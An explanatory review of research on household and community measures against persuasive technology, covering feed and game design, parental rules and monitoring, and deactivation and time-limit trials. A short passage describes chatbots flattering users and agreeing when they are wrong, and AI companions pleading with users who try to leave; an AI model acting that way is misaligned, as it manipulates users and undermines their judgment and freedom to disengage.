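# What household and community interventions against persuasive technology actually work

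## Persuasive technology and how attempts to resist it are measured

The term "persuasive technology" comes from the researcher B. J. Fogg, who defined it in *Persuasive Technology* as "any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors". The definition covers an app that reminds its owner to go for a walk. It also covers products designed to keep people using them, such as a video feed that keeps a twelve-year-old awake until one in the morning. Research on protecting children deals mostly with this second kind of product: social media, video games and, more recently, chatbots.

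To resist persuasive technology, parents set limits and talk with children about what they see, which researchers call parental mediation. Schools teach about digital products and ban phones. Groups of parents pledge to delay smartphones together, and some governments set minimum ages. Whether any of these efforts work depends on the definition of success, which varies widely between studies.

### How the products hold attention

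Much of the design relies on variable reward. A small action, such as refreshing a feed, sometimes brings a funny clip, a like or a message from a friend, but often brings nothing. Because the rewards are unpredictable, an empty refresh gives the user no reason to stop, since the next one might bring something good. *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) reprints an internal message in which a senior data scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, warned colleagues that "intermittent rewards are most effective (think slot machines)". The message describes the mechanism well, but it is one employee's concern and not a measurement of the effect.

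Endless feeds and autoplay remove the moments at which a person would otherwise decide whether to go on. A magazine has a last page, but an endless feed loads more items before the user reaches the bottom. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user intervenes. In both cases, the user continues by default and has to decide to stop. Both rely on software called a recommender system, which picks what to show next based on what the user watched or skipped before.

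In February 2026 the European Commission argued that TikTok's constant "rewarding" of users with new content puts their brains into "autopilot mode" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and add real screen-time breaks (Verfassungsblog, *Press-Release Governance*, 2026). Both findings are preliminary, and TikTok called the one against it "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

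Notifications are meant to bring people back to an app they have left. A buzz or a red badge signals that something has happened, often without showing what, so the user has to open the app to find out. Streaks count the consecutive days on which a user has done something, such as sending a friend a picture, and reset to zero after one missed day. The longer the streak, the more the user loses by missing a day, so a child may keep one going for months with little interest in the friend.

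Some video games sell random rewards, usually called loot boxes, which are a paid form of variable reward. The player pays, watches an animation, and then sees which item they have won. The most desirable items come up rarely, so nobody can tell beforehand what a particular one will cost.

Unlike a feed, a chatbot composes its material for one person during the conversation. It can flatter its user and agree even when the user is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. It can also argue one side of a question at any length and answer every doubt the user raises, with no opponent present to supply what it left out.

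An AI companion, meaning a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant, can also make leaving hard, sometimes by pleading with a user who says goodbye. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) points out that these relationships have no natural endpoint. Users of the companion app Replika have described guilt at "abandoning" their companion, and the guilt can deepen when the companion says it is hurt or afraid. Commercial aims may also make leaving harder, since the makers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. The paper presents its account of causes and harms as hypotheses, most of them untested.

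### What an intervention can change

The obvious target is exposure, meaning how much of the product reaches a person and which parts of it. Setting a time limit reduces exposure, and so does leaving the phone in the kitchen overnight.

Other measures leave the product in place and try to strengthen the person's ability to resist it. A digital literacy programme teaches people to understand, judge and control their use of digital products. Inoculation warns people of a manipulation technique and shows them a weakened example, so that they can resist the real thing later. Reducing exposure does not necessarily build this ability. A child whose parents' software blocks an app until the age of sixteen has had no exposure to it, and perhaps no practice in resisting it.

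Haidt and Rausch describe a 2023 study, led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, that asked US college students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When students were told to assume that most others on their campus would quit too, the average fell below zero, meaning they would have paid to take part. If the main drawback of quitting is being the only one who quits, then a joint pledge by a whole class addresses a problem that a rule in one household does not, even when both take away the same app.

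### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

*Time of use* is the simplest outcome, but not easy to measure. Most researchers ask people to estimate their own hours, and teenagers' estimates are often lower than the hours logged by their phones.

*Problematic use* is use that a person struggles to control and that harms daily life. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Haidt and Rausch put the usual rate at around 10%, and Facebook's own researchers estimated 12.5% of its users. Hours of use are a poor guide to it, because one teenager can play for four hours a day and still sleep well and keep up at school, while another plays for two and cannot stop.

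*Wellbeing* covers life satisfaction and mood, and in many studies also symptoms of anxiety and depression. These do not always change together, so it matters which a questionnaire measured.

*Being persuaded* means that a belief, a choice or a purchase shifts in the direction the product pushes. Trials of screen limits seldom measure this. It may be the outcome that matters most for chatbots, and measuring the other outcomes can fail to detect it, because someone can talk to a chatbot for five minutes, feel excellent afterwards and come away believing something false.

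### Study designs and their weak points

A survey correlation shows whether two things go together, but not why. Haidt and Rausch cite an analysis of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in which those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. Social media may make teenagers depressed, depressed teenagers may retreat to their phones, or trouble at home may lead to both. Following children over time helps only partly. PsyPost's *Study of 292,000 children finds screen use both predicts and follows emotional struggles* describes a case in which each seemed to contribute to the other. The problem is worse in studies of parental rules, because parents often tighten the rules when a child is already in difficulty.

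In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to receive a measure or to carry on as before. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a later gap too large for luck must come from the measure. A deactivation experiment is a randomised trial in which some users are chosen to give up a service for a set time. Some of them will cheat, so careful analysts compare everyone assigned to quit with everyone assigned to carry on, whether or not they complied. This difference is called the intention-to-treat effect, and it is also the figure a school or a parent needs, since children will cheat too. The typical weakness of these experiments is that participants know which group they are in, can often guess what the researchers hope to find, and then rate their own mood.

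When a government or school adopts a measure without randomly assigning it, researchers usually estimate its effect with a difference-in-differences design. This compares the change over time in places that adopted the measure with the change in similar places that did not. If reports of bullying fall by five percentage points in schools that banned phones and by three in schools that did not, the estimated effect of the ban is a reduction of two points. The estimate is valid only if reports would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the ban, which nobody can observe.

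Research on the spread of broadband shows how that can go wrong, because broadband can change more than people's screen habits. Most such studies link faster internet to worse mental health. But one American study covering 2000 to 2008, which Haidt and Rausch also report, found that wellbeing improved, and attributed the gain mainly to the jobs and business that broadband brought.

### Reading an effect size

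Because research teams use different questionnaires, researchers convert their results to a common unit. A standardised effect size, written as d, g or SMD, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the outcome is. An effect of 0.16 moves a child from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 56th. On the Warwick–Edinburgh scale, a common wellbeing questionnaire with a standard deviation of about seven points, that effect is roughly one point.

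An effect of 0.09 is small for one child, but whether it is small across a population is less clear. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* relays the view of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, that many scholars would call such an effect trivial, but that across millions of young people it could add up to substantial harm.

Haidt and Rausch extend this reasoning by taking a cut-off of 41 on the Warwick–Edinburgh scale, where the average is 51, as a sign of probable depression. If scores are normally distributed, about 7.7% of people fall below it. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations, the average gain in wellbeing from trials in which people cut down their use, would reduce that to about 5%, a drop of one third. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes, with little support, that everyone gains equally, including people near the bottom, and that a result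 from short trials with volunteers would hold for a whole population.

### The dispute over how much harm there is

In *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other*, Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) followed 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester with yearly surveys from 2021 to 2023. The pupils were twelve and a half on average at the start. They reported how many hours they spent on social media on weekdays, how often they played video games, and how often they had feelings such as worry.

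In the first survey, heavier social media use went with more symptoms, with a correlation of 0.24 for girls and 0.10 for boys (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). The team then separated lasting differences between pupils from changes within each pupil. A girl who spent more time on social media than usual for her did not, on average, have more symptoms than usual for her a year later. The standardised effect was −0.006 for girls and no further from zero than −0.034 for boys, and gaming did not predict later symptoms either. This null result is fairly informative, because even at the top of the margin of error, an extra daily hour would add only about 0.014 standard deviations to a girl's symptoms a year later.

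Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a yearly survey cannot catch harm that comes and goes between autumns. In the first two surveys, girls whose use was above their own usual level also had more symptoms at the time, and the model cannot show which led to which. Two of the researchers later wrote that banning social media for under-16s was unlikely to affect teenagers' mental health in the long term. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* objected that this went beyond their data. The objection is fair, because the Manchester pupils' use rose and fell while their friends stayed on the apps, and the study did not observe a ban.

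In another large cohort, by contrast, more social media use was followed by more depressive symptoms. HealthDay's *Higher social media use tied to subsequent depressive symptoms in youth* (2025) reports this result for 11,876 American children who were aged nine or ten at the start. The American children were younger, which may or may not explain the difference.

Haidt and Rausch read the whole record as proof of harm. They acknowledge making "the case for the prosecution" and ask for the standard of a civil court, where the more likely account wins. Their evidence includes testimony from young people, parents, teachers and company insiders, and a pooled analysis of 32 experiments with 5,544 participants. In that analysis, cutting down on social media improved depression (effect size 0.19) and anxiety (0.28). The psychologist Chris Ferguson had pooled 27 studies and found an effect size of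 0.088, with a margin of error that included zero. Other researchers then split Ferguson's studies by length and found that breaks of under a week made people feel worse (−0.175), while longer ones made them feel better (0.156).

Haidt and Rausch also count harms that can't be measured by hours of use. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app within the past week.

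Some of the disagreement comes from reading different papers. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health and found that they shared less than 1% of their sources. Still, the two sides contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. The average effect of hours of use over a year can be close to zero even if a minority are seriously harmed and quitting brings some relief in the following weeks. The Manchester figures do not fit well with the idea that each extra hour does lasting damage to a typical teenager.

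### Why less use may not mean more wellbeing

The standard deviation of daily social media use among the Manchester girls was about two and a half hours, so a household rule that cuts half an hour would reduce use by a fifth of a standard deviation. Even if social media's effect on symptoms explained the whole correlation of 0.24, that cut would reduce symptoms by only about 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a median girl to the 52nd percentile. A trial would need more than 6,000 children in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that change. All 32 experiments in the pooled analysis enrolled fewer than that in total. A trial with two hundred families can therefore show convincingly that a rule reduced screen time, but it has almost no chance of showing how that affected anyone's mood.

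Ordinary reasons could also prevent any gain. Children replace one screen with another. In Manchester, girls who gamed more than usual in the second year spent less time on social media in the third. In a Pew Research Center survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and a child who leaves while her friends stay loses that connection. If a teenager scrolls because she is unhappy, she will still be unhappy after her phone is taken away.

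Low wellbeing among teenagers may have causes other than social media. The World Happiness Report (2026) compares girls in Britain and Ireland who feel they belong at their school with girls who do not. The gap in life satisfaction is four times as large as the gap between light and heavy users of social media. This is a survey correlation, so the direction of cause is uncertain, but it suggests that a screen-time rule leaves much of a teenager's wellbeing unaffected.

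## What surveys show about parents' rules, talk and monitoring

Most research on what parents can do about persuasive technology consists of questionnaires. Researchers ask teenagers, and less often their parents, about rules and conversations at home, and compare the answers with how much trouble the teenager has stopping. Across tens of thousands of families, rules and talk are, on average, almost unrelated to problematic use. They may have no effect, or parents may act mostly when something is already going wrong, in which case a single questionnaire could miss a real benefit.

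### What parents do

Researchers first sorted parents' efforts to manage television into types, and later applied those types to the internet. *Restrictive mediation* limits time, content or access. For example, a twelve-year-old boy may play for an hour after homework on school days, and the console shuts off when the hour is up. *Active mediation* is talking with the child about what they watch or play. If the boy spends his birthday money on loot boxes, his mother might work out with him how much he paid for the one item he wanted. *Shared use* is watching or playing together. His father might play a racing game with him on Saturdays and learn why players can't leave in the middle of a race.

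*Linking parental mediation practices to adolescents' problematic online screen use* (Nielsen, Favez and colleagues, 2019) adds two more types: monitoring, such as checking which sites a child visits without bringing it up, and doing nothing.

In *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices and Adolescents' Problematic Social Media Use*, Geurts, Vossen and colleagues (2024) distinguish parents' standing rules, such as no phone in the bedroom at night, from reactive restrictions, where a parent tells the child on the spot to turn the device off. Most studies don't distinguish between the two.

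Parents also combine rules, talk and monitoring, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries* (Wang, 2026) found a correlation of 0.40 between restriction and active mediation (talk) in surveys of teenagers, and both correlated more strongly with monitoring. A benefit that a survey links to talk may therefore come from rules the same parents set.

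### The pooled correlations

*The associations of adolescent problematic internet use with parenting* (Lukavská, Hrabec and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 40 reports with 91,312 participants. The figures for restriction come from 36,997 of these participants, and the figures for talk from 30,545. In the table, a negative correlation means that more mediation goes with less problematic use, and the number of samples is in brackets.

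| | Restrictive mediation | Active mediation |
|---|---|---|
| All problematic use | 0.01 (16) | −0.02 (11) |
| General internet use | −0.08 (8) | −0.05 (5) |
| Gaming | 0.16 (5) | 0.00 (3) |
| Participants up to 14 | 0.03 (4) | −0.01 (3) |
| Participants over 14 | 0.25 (3) | 0.00 (3) |

Only the 0.25 for older teenagers, based on three samples with 3,405 participants, is clearly different from zero, and there more restriction goes with more problematic use rather than less. The gaming figure of 0.16 is borderline. Lukavská and colleagues give no figure for social media alone.

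The average correlation for restriction was 0.01, but individual studies found correlations from −0.51 to 0.37. The team estimates that the true correlation in a new population could lie anywhere between −0.41 and 0.42. Each study used its own questions about mediation, which probably explains some of the variation.

Nielsen and colleagues had earlier reviewed 18 publications on internet use, with 81,002 adolescents, and 9 on gaming, with 12,915. They counted how many studies linked each parental practice to less problematic use and how many linked it to more. For general internet use, the results for talk were fairly good: six studies linked it to less problematic use and four found no link. Of twelve studies on restriction, six linked it to less problematic use, three linked it to more, and three found no link.

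Three of the four gaming studies found no link between parents' talk and gaming problems, and in the fourth, boys whose parents talked more had more problems. The effect of restrictions may depend on how parents impose them. In a French survey of 434 pupils, mild limits were associated with fewer gaming problems among boys, while severe, punitive limits were associated with more among girls.

The review includes only one study of problematic social media use, which covered 352 Dutch pupils. Here too, boys whose parents talked more had more problems. When the researchers followed the pupils over time, parental restriction predicted fewer problems later, but only among girls.

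Counting studies this way treats a survey of 296 people the same as one of 18,709, so the pooled figures deserve more weight. They are less favorable to talk than the count of six against four suggests.

A 2022 meta-analysis by Fam and colleagues, which pooled 41 studies with 47,264 children and adolescents, also found no significant overall relation between restriction and problematic use. Geurts, Koning and colleagues (2025) report in *Parental Internet-Specific Rules and the Onset of Adolescents' Problematic Social Media Use* that when Fam and colleagues split the results by age, restriction was associated with less problematic use among children but not among adolescents.

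A newer and larger synthesis, the conference abstract *Meta-Analysis of the Associations between Digital Parenting and Children's Positive Digital Well-being* (2026), covers 639 results from 88 studies but uses a broader outcome. It links positive forms of mediation to children's "positive digital well-being". Wang adds that shared use was the practice most protective against negative outcomes in the full analysis. Nielsen and colleagues found less support for shared use, since five of the eight studies they reviewed on it showed no link with problematic use.

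Giovanelli, da Silva and colleagues (2025) are far more positive. In *Parental mediation in the use of screens by children and adolescents*, they call mediation a significant protective factor against excessive internet use and gaming dependence. But they reviewed 27 studies, mostly one-off surveys, without pooling the figures, so their conclusion adds little to the near-zero averages. They also point out that parents report more mediation than their children do, so results can depend on who answers the survey.

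The most consistent relation in Lukavská and colleagues' data is between problematic use and parental warmth, which isn't specific to screens. The two correlated at −0.17 across 24 samples and 58,401 participants, and the team expects the relation to be negative in nearly any population. In one of their earlier studies, 3% of teenagers with authoritative parents, who combine warmth with firm expectations, had symptoms of problematic internet use, compared with 8% of the whole sample. A correlation of −0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation between teenagers. Causation may also run the other way, because a boy who argues with his parents every evening about a game will probably rate them as less warm.

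### How a helpful rule can look harmful

Reverse causation is a more serious problem for rules, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 families, 200 have a child who is strongly drawn to games. Without strict rules, 60% of those 200 children would develop problematic use, as would 10% of the children in the other 800 families. The example assumes that strict rules halve both risks, to 30% and 5%.

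Parents notice how strongly their child is drawn to the technology. So 180 of the 200 families with a child who is strongly drawn to it set strict rules, compared with only 240 of the other 800.

| | Strongly drawn children with problematic use | Other children with problematic use | All children with problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 54 of 180 | 12 of 240 | 66 of 420 (15.7%) |
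| No strict rules | 12 of 20 | 56 of 560 | 68 of 580 (11.7%) |

A survey of these families would find more problematic use in the strict households, even though the rules halved every child's risk. If 140 of the 200 families, rather than 180, had set strict rules, the rates would be almost the same, at 14.2% and 14.8%.

Comparing children who were equally drawn to games would solve this. Within each of the two groups, children in strict households do better. But researchers would have to know which children were strongly drawn to games in the first place, and parents know things about their child that no questionnaire covers.

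Following families over time does not fully settle whether limits cause problems or respond to them. In *Predicting Adolescents' Problematic Social Media Use From Profiles of Internet-Specific Parenting Practices* (2023), Geurts's team found that among supportive families, teenagers whose parents set more limits had higher symptom scores later on. The team thought it more plausible that parents had anticipated problems, for instance because the child had little self-control, than that the limits had made things worse. A survey of 248 American parents also linked restriction to more problematic internet use. In the summary carried by Newswise, one of the researchers said that without a longitudinal study "we don't know the direction of influence".

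The example shows that a correlation of zero, or even a mildly positive one like the 0.16 for gaming, is compatible with rules having a large benefit. It is equally compatible with rules having no benefit or doing harm.

### Studies that follow the same families

In their 2024 study, Geurts and colleagues questioned 1,928 Dutch pupils, aged 10 to 16 at the start, in 2016, 2017 and 2018. They compared each family with its own usual level and tested whether a change in parents' behaviour predicted a change in the teenager's symptoms of problematic social media use a year later, and vice versa. A rise in symptoms predicted a change in parents' behaviour, with standardised effects of about 0.25, but neither standing rules nor reactive restrictions predicted later symptoms.

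The parents more often told their children to stop, but they also dropped their standing rules, possibly because the rules seemed to have failed. My invented parents would have reacted somewhat differently.

Reverse causation can therefore bias a survey in either direction. Reactive restrictions look harmful because they follow trouble, while standing rules look protective because parents drop them once trouble has started. A questionnaire that mixes the two could make rules look harmful or protective, which may be one reason the pooled studies disagree so much.

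The null result for rules does not exclude a benefit of up to about 0.07, which is moderate by the team's benchmarks. Only 712 pupils were still taking part in the third year, and those who left had reported more symptoms at the start. The team also found almost no lasting differences in symptoms between teenagers and so did not separate these out, which means the comparison is not purely within families.

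Most Dutch children get their first smartphone from about the age of nine, so the study could not show what happens when parents set rules from the start. Geurts and colleagues came closer in a 2025 study. They selected 315 adolescents with at most one symptom and followed them for about a year and a half, from 2020 into 2022, to see who developed two or more. Strict rules made no difference overall, but stricter rules predicted a lower risk of developing symptoms below about age 12.3 and a higher risk above age 15.7.

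The age difference is fairly convincing, since it agrees with Fam and colleagues' split and with the 0.25 for older teenagers. The separate estimates for younger and older adolescents are less certain, because both only just reach statistical significance. It is also doubtful that rules harm sixteen-year-olds, because few parents are still strict about the internet by that age, and those who are may be responding to a problem their child already has.

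Parents tend to become less involved during these years. Wang grouped the European teenagers by how much mediation they reported, and the share with disengaged parents rose from 35.5% to 53.6% in two years. Only about 2% of teenagers with disengaged parents moved to the most active group from one year to the next. Wang takes this as a reason to reach parents when children are 10 to 13. Teenagers with disengaged parents reported somewhat lower wellbeing, but group membership explained only about 1% to 2% of the differences, and the same teenagers reported both mediation and wellbeing at the same time.

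The newest large study of parenting and gaming is American. In *Prospective associations between media parenting practices and adolescent video game use*, Nagata, Sportsman and colleagues (2026) asked the parents of 7,407 adolescents, aged about 13, how they handled screens, then looked at the adolescents' gaming one and two years later, adjusting for how much they had played before. Each extra point on a four-point scale of limiting screen time predicted 0.14 fewer hours of gaming per weekend day, or about eight minutes. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would correspond to about 25 minutes less, out of an average of three and a half to four hours. Adolescents whose parents limited screen time more also had slightly lower odds of playing games rated for adults.

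Limits did not predict less problematic gaming, however. Monitoring predicted less only among boys, by 0.03 points on a six-point scale, which is too little for anyone to notice. Children whose parents used screens as a reward or to control behaviour later played more, by about ten minutes for each step on the scale measuring this practice, and had marginally more gaming problems.

Older follow-up studies described by Nielsen and colleagues had conflicting results. Among 1,801 pupils in Taiwan, family conflict and a lack of restrictions both predicted who would develop problematic internet use within a year. In a Dutch study, restrictions predicted more problematic use, while talk predicted less. With gaming, parents stepped up their efforts after problems appeared, but the problems did not visibly decrease.

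The follow-up studies confirm that children's behaviour shapes what parents do, and they give some support to early rules, but they have not revealed a large benefit from parents' rules, talk or monitoring. Randomised trials could settle more, but *Family-Based Preventive Interventions for Problematic Internet Use Among Children and Adolescents* (2026), the plan for a review of family-based prevention programmes, still describes the evidence on prevention as "limited and fragmented".

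### Project MYST

Meta and the University of Chicago surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents for an internal Meta study known as Project MYST. The study became public in 2026, when a lawyer cited it at a trial in Los Angeles. The lawyer represented a young woman identified as Kaley, who had sued social media companies with her mother over products they called addictive and dangerous. According to Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction* (2026), the researchers found that parental supervision had little relation to teenagers' attentiveness to their own social media use, and parents and teenagers agreed on this. Teenagers who had been through stressful life events found it harder to moderate their use.

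A result near zero is roughly what one would expect from the pooled studies, since a simple correlation across 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. Because parents and teenagers agreed, faulty reporting by one side is also a less likely explanation.

But a survey of this kind can't justify the word "ineffective" in the headline. Reverse causation could hide a benefit here too. Attentiveness to one's own use is also a narrow measure, because a time limit might cut a teenager's evening use by an hour without making her more attentive to the use that remains.

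The result on stress also has several possible explanations. Teenagers may turn to their phones to cope, or compulsive use may cause stressful events, such as failing at school. A divorce could also upset a teenager and leave both parents with less time to supervise. If stress causes compulsive use, that would help explain why limits reduce hours more readily than symptoms.

### Parental control software

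Parental controls are a form of restrictive mediation that uses software to cap hours, block apps or filter content. Surveys rarely separate them from spoken rules, so there is little evidence on the software itself.

Many families seem to do without parental-control software. Wang describes a Spanish survey of 4,371 students in which 26% fell into a group labelled "technological mediation". Another 21% had parents who did a lot of every kind of mediation, including technical controls. The remaining students, about half, were in groups where such software did not stand out.

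In a Malaysian survey included in Nielsen and colleagues' review, technical limits were associated with fewer gaming problems, while spoken restrictions and monitoring were associated with more. Software might work better than spoken rules, perhaps because it ends a session without an argument. But the survey covered only 296 young people, with an average age of 19.6, and parents who still filter the internet for a nineteen-year-old are unusual.

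Children can also get round the controls, for example by switching from a capped phone to an old tablet, a friend's phone or a second account their parents don't know about. Wang suggests that the shift to mobile devices has made rules harder to enforce in general.

The possible loss of trust is harder to determine. Wang expects secret monitoring and unexplained limits to work worse than limits that parents explain, based on self-determination theory, which holds that people do better when they feel they have some choice. Geurts and colleagues (2024) worry that a ban can make the forbidden thing more attractive and deprive the child of practice in stopping.

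The Dutch data give little support to these plausible ideas. Reactive restrictions did not predict more symptoms a year later. In the 2025 study, rules worked no better when parents had involved the adolescent in setting them. Neither study tested whether teenagers trusted their parents less, which could matter a good deal to a family regardless of any effect on screen use.

### Parents' own phones

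Parents' own device habits correlate more strongly with children's problematic media use than rules or talk do. *Parental Technoference and Child Problematic Media Use* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 60,555 participants. "Technoference" is the interruption of time between people by a device, as when a father reads his messages while his daughter tells him about her day. The more parents did this, the more problematic use their children had, with a correlation of 0.296.

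The correlation between parents' phone distraction and children's phone use is sizeable for this field, but it accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and 50 of the 53 studies come from China. It was 0.306 in one-off surveys and 0.223 in the seven studies that followed children over time. Even those seven don't establish which behaviour leads to the other, because the analysis correlated parents' early distraction with children's later use without adjusting for children's use at the start. Teenagers' constant phone use may well lead their parents to use their own phones more.

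Zhang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.313 for both parents and about 0.21 for a mother or father alone, and concluded that two distracted parents are worse than one. But the gap may come from the wording of the questions. By their own description, most of the studies in the "both parents" group asked about parents in general, while the others asked about each parent separately.

*Parental risk factors and moderators of prolonged digital use*, a meta-analysis of 52 studies with 54,334 children, found the link in preschoolers too, with a correlation of 0.24 between parents' digital use and children's long hours of use.

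The American gaming study found much less. Parents' screen use in front of their child did not clearly predict how long the child played one or two years later, or whether the gaming became problematic. It predicted only slightly higher odds of playing games rated for adults. Screen use at family meals was a better predictor. Each step up the four-point scale was associated with about ten more minutes of gaming per weekend day and very slightly more problematic gaming.

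## Randomised trials of cutting down use at home

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who cuts down, so a worried parent's decision to act can't distort the comparison as it does in surveys of household rules. Researchers have run dozens of these trials on social media use, but almost all the participants were adults, many of them students, and hardly any trial lasted longer than a month.

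In the simplest trials, participants are asked to stop using a service altogether. In others, they are given a daily limit, such as ten minutes per app, or an overnight curfew. They may have to keep to the rule themselves, or software may block the apps. Some software only interrupts the user. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* describes a trial of Wellspent, which shows a full-screen reminder once a session passes the user's own limit and then lets the user carry on.

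Trials of cutting down social media use have no equivalent of a dummy pill. Participants know what they have been asked to do, and their expectations can affect how they rate their mood. Giving both groups a target, one stricter than the other, reduces this problem. Wezel et al. (2021) asked one group to halve its social media use for a week and another to cut it by 10%. But this design also makes the groups differ less, so any effect is harder to detect.

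### Paying adults to leave Facebook and Instagram

The first large deactivation experiment ran in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much they would want to be paid to give up the site for those four weeks. About 61% named a sum below $102. The team paid a random subset of these users to deactivate their accounts and compared them with the rest of that 61%.

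More than 90% of those paid to quit did so, which the team verified by checking their public profile pages. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. When the team asked about wellbeing in brief daily text messages, the difference was in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

Participants who left Facebook also knew less about the news (by 0.19) and scored lower on an overall index of political polarisation (by 0.16). Both effects were larger than the effect on wellbeing. Few other trials of cutting down use measure opinions.

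Two years later, two of the same researchers, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, ran a much larger experiment with Meta and a new team. Meta could not block publication. The study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The others got $25 to stay off for the first week only.

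Because people in the control group were also paid to deactivate their accounts for a week, the experiment measures the effect of five additional weeks of deactivation. During those five weeks, about 90% of the control group used the platform on any given day, compared with 15% to 20% of the group still being paid to stay away.

Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state, a combined measure of how often they felt happy, depressed or anxious, by 0.060 standard deviations. That would move the median user to about the 52nd percentile. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 standard deviations, but that result was not statistically significant after the team corrected for the many outcomes they had examined.

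These estimates measure the effect of actually staying away. The intention-to-treat effects, which cover everyone offered the $150, work out at about 0.05 for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The two sets of estimates are close because compliance was high, but few households could pay a teenager $150 for the same compliance.

The benefit may be larger for some users. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111, more than twice the estimate for any other group. This matches a common worry about Instagram and young women, but the team had not planned the comparison in advance, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

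In the 2020 experiment, roughly a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phone use. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total phone use fell by only nine minutes. People who left Instagram spent all of the 20 minutes they saved on other apps. Participants in the 2018 experiment reported spending less time on other online activities too, and more time watching television alone or seeing friends and family. The tracked figures are more reliable than people's recollections, but they do not cover laptops or televisions.

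So we can learn little from the Instagram result about spending less time on a phone. It shows the effect of replacing Instagram with other apps, which people probably also do when their household bans only one app.

Allcott and colleagues also used their data to test the methods that most surveys rely on. They estimated the effect of social media by comparing heavier users with lighter ones, and again by following the same people over time. The estimates from both methods differed unpredictably from the experimental result, and some had the wrong sign. The surveys of parents' rules use the same methods, which is another reason to give their findings little weight.

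### Asking people to use less

A daily limit sounds more realistic for a family than giving up an app completely. In the best-known trial of one, Melissa Hunt and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania randomly assigned 143 undergraduates either to carry on as usual or to spend no more than ten minutes a day on each of Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. After three weeks, loneliness and depression had fallen more in the limited group, but HealthDay (2018) reports no difference in anxiety, self-esteem, fear of missing out or support from other people.

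Harvard Health's *Does social media make you lonely?* reports that anxiety and fear of missing out fell during the trial, which the researchers attributed to students monitoring their own use. The limit itself does not explain the change, since the group with the limit did no better than the control group on either measure.

A team at Carleton University in Canada tried and failed to repeat the result. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes four studies. The first three enrolled 644 iPhone users under 30 who averaged nearly three hours of social media a day. The researchers told some of them to limit it, generally to 30 minutes a day, for three weeks. Of the 346 people with a time limit who provided later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes a day in even one week, according to screenshots from their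 phones.

In the fourth study, with 229 young adults, the team raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of those given the limit did not keep to it on any of the 21 days, and two people kept to it every day. Wellbeing did not differ between the groups in any of the four studies.

The Carleton studies are good evidence that telling young adults to use less does not work when they don't particularly want to. Hardly anyone in them used much less, so they are poor evidence on whether using less would make anyone happier. Hunt's finding, which came from 143 students and was never very secure, therefore remains unconfirmed but not refuted.

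Other trials of limits had better results. Depression, anxiety and fear of missing out decreased among young adults in emotional distress who cut down to an hour of social media a day for three weeks (Dolan, 2024, *Experiment finds limiting social media use can reduce mental health issues*). A similar limit reduced loneliness among young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety (Dolan, 2026, *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness*). In an Iowa State University trial of a 30-minute limit, participants who missed the target but still cut back also benefited, according to The Hospitalist. People who already feel bad may have more to gain from a limit, and perhaps more reason to keep to it.

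Blocking software should help people comply, but only if they leave it on. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones*, asked 467 adults to install an app that blocked all internet access on their iPhones for two weeks. Calls and texts still worked, and participants could go online on a computer. Wellbeing, mental health and the ability to sustain attention all improved compared with people who had not yet started the block. Yet only about a quarter of the volunteers kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days.

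### Why the pooled results disagree

*The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pools 32 experiments, and Haidt and Rausch cite it as evidence of harm. Restricting social media improved wellbeing by 0.17 overall (margin of error 0.08 to 0.27), which Burnell and colleagues call "only weak support" for restricting use.

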